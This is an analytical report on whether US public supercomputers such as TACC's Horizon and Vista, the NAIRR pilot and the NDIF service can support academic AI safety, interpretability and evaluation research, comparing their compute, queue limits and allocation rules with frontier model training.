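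Many commercial models are trained with less compute than the record. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) cited an Anthropic statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. A training run of that size would occupy all of Horizon for about nine and a half months. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

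If the statement is right, a university team that had Horizon to itself and already knew the methods could in principle have trained some of 2026's commercial models in under a year. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer with a million H100-equivalents can try many designs before committing to one, while a team with enough compute for only one run has to get the design right the first time. I therefore expect the gap to matter more for developing new training methods than for repeating known ones.

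### Why no team gets the whole machine

The largest GPU queue in the TACC guide accepts jobs of up to 256 nodes, about a quarter of Horizon's GPU section, and the ordinary queue accepts jobs of up to 64. Jobs in both queues can run for up to 48 hours, TACC's usual limit. TACC's *User Services Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) rules out exceptions because the limit balances access across all users.

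AI training can continue past the time limit because a program can save its state at regular intervals, a practice called checkpointing, and the next job can resume from there. The limit on nodes is a bigger obstacle. On 256 nodes, training GPT-3 would take three and a half days, the trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time would take 34 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three years. These figures exclude any time that each new 48-hour job spends in the queue.

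Jobs wait because demand exceeds capacity. In June 2024, Stanzione said that researchers wanted about five times as much computing as TACC had, despite years of growth. In September 2025, TACC lowered the limit on how many jobs a user could submit from ten times the number allowed to run at once to four times, according to ACCESS (2025), the NSF program that connects researchers with shared supercomputers. Very large jobs also waste computing time on a busy machine, because as smaller jobs finish, the scheduler must keep the freed nodes idle until it has enough.

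Allocations also limit how much researchers can use Horizon. According to *LCCF Allocations*, TACC offers 125,000 to 500,000 service units for the machine's first six months, each worth an hour on two GPUs. Applicants must normally work at a US institution, publish their results and already have peer-reviewed research funding. They have ten pages to explain why they need a machine this large and why other computers won't do. A panel of independent experts ranks the proposals, TACC cuts the lower-ranked requests significantly, and NSF gives final approval. Each lead researcher may hold only one Horizon project, including any awarded through NAIRR.

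TACC describes the top award as nearly 5 percent of the system's annual capacity. But the GPUs alone supply 17.5 million service units a year by TACC's definition, so the top award of 500,000 units is closer to 3 percent. Under the same assumptions as before, that award provides 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training GPT-3 would use 9 percent of it. Training the trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time would use 83 percent, leaving little for experiments or failed runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 28 top awards, and training Grok 4 would need 139.

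Most of these limits are policy choices. Horizon's network connects every GPU node to every other at full speed, and TACC can change its queue limits without notice. Nine days on the whole GPU section is about 2.4 percent of a year, which is less than a top award already provides. TACC could therefore fit in one open trillion-parameter run of the less compute-intensive kind each year if it stopped everyone else's GPU jobs for more than a week. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the GPUs for almost 80 percent of the year.

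## Can public supercomputers support independent safety and evaluation research?

Most safety research needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether universities can check companies' work. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, argued that the gap weakens outside scrutiny. In their account, companies train most influential models but are less inclined than academics to publish the flaws they find, so it matters whether academics can work with models of similar size. The paper recommends that public computing programs prioritize safety, security and interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs).

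Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine learning models and called a model large-scale if it used more compute than three-quarters of the models of its time. Academic labs' share of large-scale models fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that no notable model of 2024 came from academia.

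These figures cover who builds models but not who examines them. The paper's closest evidence is on code release, from 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 49 percent for all-company teams, a rate estimated with the paper's statistical model. With so few papers, that difference is uncertain.

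Some of the paper's other evidence suggests that scrutiny depends more on access to models than on the ability to build them. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT-family models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. The paper's example of why independence matters, a 2021 critique of large language models, needed almost no computing. Google reportedly dismissed an employee who had co-written the critique after it came out.

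### What researchers say limits them

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of US researchers conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Ninety percent of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would hire people first and a fifth would buy compute first. Academics and company researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects.

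The survey is useful evidence against the claim that compute limits everyone, but it provides little evidence about the study of frontier models. Only 533 of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact list responded, all before the release of ChatGPT. The survey also counted GPU-hours on old and new chips equally. More importantly, researchers choose projects they can carry out. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". People who have adapted in this way will report few problems with compute, even if its scarcity determined what they study. The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough, especially the academics among them.

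*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) asked academics more concrete questions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The survey had only 50 respondents, and the team recruited them through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

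The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can consider talent the main factor in a good project and still be unable to run a large model. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 41 percent of respondents couldn't run a job across more than one server on their institution's cluster. These respondents can't run the largest open-weight models, even though anyone can download the models' parameters.

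### How much compute each kind of study needs

Testing a model through a company's interface takes the least local compute, because the company's machines run the model while the researcher sends prompts and scores the answers. The cost is mainly access fees, which a supercomputer can't reduce unless the developer allows the model to run on it.

The computing power needed to study open-weight models varies much more. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, says that running an existing model or fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) typically takes four to eight H100s. Work on small models can take much less. For *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), researchers traced the parts of a model responsible for a particular behavior. They ran some comparisons on a Mac and others on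 ordinary CPU nodes, but using other language models to label the findings took five days on four-GPU nodes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), an interpretability study of models that control robots, took about 10,000 GPU-hours, much of it on a cluster of eight A100s, and produced more than 7 terabytes of data.

Memory is the first obstacle to running the largest open-weight models. A trillion parameters stored at one byte (8 bits) each fill 1 terabyte. Each of Horizon's GPUs has about 186 gigabytes, so six could hold the parameters, but the model also needs memory for its intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text. A more practical minimum is two full nodes, which together have eight GPUs and about 1.5 terabytes. Each of Vista's GPU nodes has a single 96-gigabyte GPU, so a team would need 11 nodes to hold the parameters and 16 to match those 1.5 terabytes. Eight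 GPUs are 0.2 percent of Horizon's total, and 16 are just under 3 percent of Vista's.

Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory. Common training methods store about 16 bytes per parameter, because they also store information about how each one should change. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, or the memory of at least 86 Horizon GPUs. Storing intermediate results would probably raise that to well over 100 GPUs, which is still within the 256 that Horizon's ordinary queue allows. Many researchers avoid most of this memory use by training only a small set of added parameters.

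Safety researchers can also learn from training small models from scratch. For example, they might train two versions of a model that differ in one known way and test whether an auditing method detects the difference. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from timed tests that four A100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days.

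The table compares these examples with 250,000 GPU-hours, the smallest Horizon award in the machine's first six months. It treats all GPUs as equal, so it overstates the share of the award that studies run on older chips would need.

| Work | GPU-hours | Share of the smallest award |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling the internal signals of three small models | 480 or more | 0.2% or more |
| Training Pythia-1B once | 1,700 | 0.7% |
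| Running a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs for 30 days | 5,800 | 2.3% |
| Interpretability study of robot models | 10,000 | 4% |
| Repeating a 10^26 FLOP training run | 28 million | about 110 awards |

The first four would fit easily on Horizon, but each is too small for an award there. A typical interpretability project therefore belongs on Vista or a smaller system. Horizon would suit a larger program, such as one that trains a hundred models of a billion parameters each with different planted flaws, or one that fine-tunes the biggest open-weight models many times.

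A large public supercomputer in Britain has supported safety research. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from the philanthropically funded group Geodesic Research, tested a way of intervening partway through a language model's training. According to its acknowledgments, the work was "made possible only" by access to Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, granted the time. On Horizon, by contrast, safety projects compete for time with projects from every other science.

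### Safety projects on American public machines

The NAIRR Task Force named AI auditing, testing, evaluation and safety among the areas that shared computing could advance, and it made trustworthy AI one of NAIRR's four goals. According to MeriTalk, NSF and the Department of Energy invited applications to the pilot's first round for projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and accepted 35. The reviewers seem to have interpreted that priority loosely, since the topics that the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024) listed for the round included permafrost mapping and agricultural pests as well as language model safety and security. NSF's director said that reviewers had judged 50 projects positively but the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

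Several later projects clearly concern safety. Florida Atlantic University's *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant* describes a project there on defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The defenses are also meant to reduce false answers about images and text. One of the four projects featured in the slides *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) dealt with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. AI Alliance's *NAIRR Deep Partnership Program* lists a Boston University project on interpreting models that handle both images and text.

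A few examples don't show how much of NAIRR's computing goes to safety research. Antypas breaks down usage by scientific field, and a safety project could fall under computer science or several other headings. NSF could answer the question by publishing how many GPU-hours it awards for evaluation, interpretability and security.

There is even less evidence of safety research at TACC. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives one example of the pilot's work on a TACC machine, an award of 5,000 hours on Lonestar to Nobel laureate David Baker for protein modeling. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) used Vista for AI research, but it studied how language models reason, not safety. TACC also supplies computing under contract to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on AI testing. But the work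 that *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) credits to that contract was on analyzing materials.

We found no safety, interpretability or evaluation study with a documented link to TACC. This is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers often name their computing center only in a paper's acknowledgments, and Horizon has been open for less than three weeks. Still, the case for doing safety research at TACC currently rests on what its machines could do.

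Other NSF-funded centers have a clearer record than TACC of supporting safety research. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) used GPUs in San Diego and at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois to study how to influence a model's behavior and watch for problems. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used NCSA's DeltaAI, which has the same type of Grace-Hopper chip as Vista. Both projects got their computing time through ACCESS, so neither needed a special program for safety research. Vista's hardware would not have prevented TACC from hosting the second study.

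### Sharing one copy of a large model

NSF has also funded a service for studying the inner workings of large models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps open-weight models loaded on public GPUs and lets researchers experiment on them over the internet. Northeastern University leads it with a $9 million NSF award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF does not run at TACC. NCSA originally announced that it would run on DeltaAI, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it now runs on Delta, another machine at the Illinois center.

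*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. A researcher writes a short program with NNsight, an extension of the widely used AI software PyTorch. The program might record the numbers passing through one layer of the model, or replace some of them to see how the answer changes. NNsight records these steps as a graph of operations instead of running them immediately. It sends the graph to NDIF's servers, which run it on the loaded model and return the results. The researcher can develop the method locally on a small model, then run the same code on a large one.

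On NDIF, many teams share one loaded copy of a model, which is much more efficient than giving every team its own. On an ordinary supercomputer, each team that wanted to examine a trillion-parameter model would reserve at least eight Horizon GPUs and load a terabyte of parameters, even if each experiment lasted less than a second. NDIF is free to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. TACC could host a similar service with only a few Horizon nodes for each model.

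NDIF's researchers also see it as a way to give outsiders access to models that companies won't release. Bau Lab, which works on the project at Northeastern, calls the approach a middle ground because outsiders can examine and alter a model's internals without getting a copy of it. In principle, a company could offer its closed models this way. The main difficulty is persuading one to do so, since such detailed access could expose trade secrets or help someone copy the model.

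### Does access matter more than compute?

Outsiders can examine closed models only with the company's cooperation. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The next month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

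These evaluators can study questions that researchers using a supercomputer center cannot, such as how a company's strongest unreleased model behaves. But the companies choose the evaluators, set the terms, and could presumably end the arrangements if the results became too damaging. Besiroglu and colleagues saw company-controlled access and outside audits as complements to public compute. They suggested that NAIRR could set a standard protocol for such access, which would give the companies less control over the terms.

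A researcher with an allocation at TACC and an open-weight model doesn't need a developer's permission to choose a question, repeat someone else's experiment or publish an unwelcome result. The main limitation is that an open-weight model may behave differently from the closed one that worries the public. Methods are likely to carry over better than findings about a particular model. For instance, researchers could work in public on open-weight models to develop and criticize a technique for detecting deception before an evaluator uses it inside a company. I think this is the best argument for public compute in safety research, and the work requires far less compute than the companies have.

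Companies are still involved in publicly funded research. Antypas counted 26 company and nonprofit partners in the NAIRR pilot, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. By March 2025, government agencies had supported 266 of the pilot's projects and companies had supported 172, with some receiving both kinds of support. A researcher who studies a company's model with credits from that company has a reason to be careful, even if nobody interferes. The Boston University interpretability project belongs to a program run with IBM. Geodesic Research ran its experiments on a public machine but used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade results.

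Government support comes with its own priorities. The NAIRR pilot's first call reflected President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, which has since been revoked. Interpretability, security and trust remain among NAIRR's goals, but Bruch quotes the operations center's deputy director as saying that it is specifically aligned with the Genesis Mission. A panel of scientists may also rate an audit of an existing model below a project that promises a discovery, because audits often repeat earlier work and may find no problems.

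Allocations are also getting harder to obtain. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 percent fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 and that its funding rate fell from 26 to 19 percent. Because of Horizon's funding requirement, a researcher who doesn't get a grant may also lose access to the machine. The award that supports ACCESS, which provided computing time for the two studies in San Diego and Illinois, is due to end in 2027. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities already received about three-quarters of the computing time on the national machines from 2014 to 2023. In its summary of the 2022 survey, CSET warned that large-scale public compute could make such inequalities worse.
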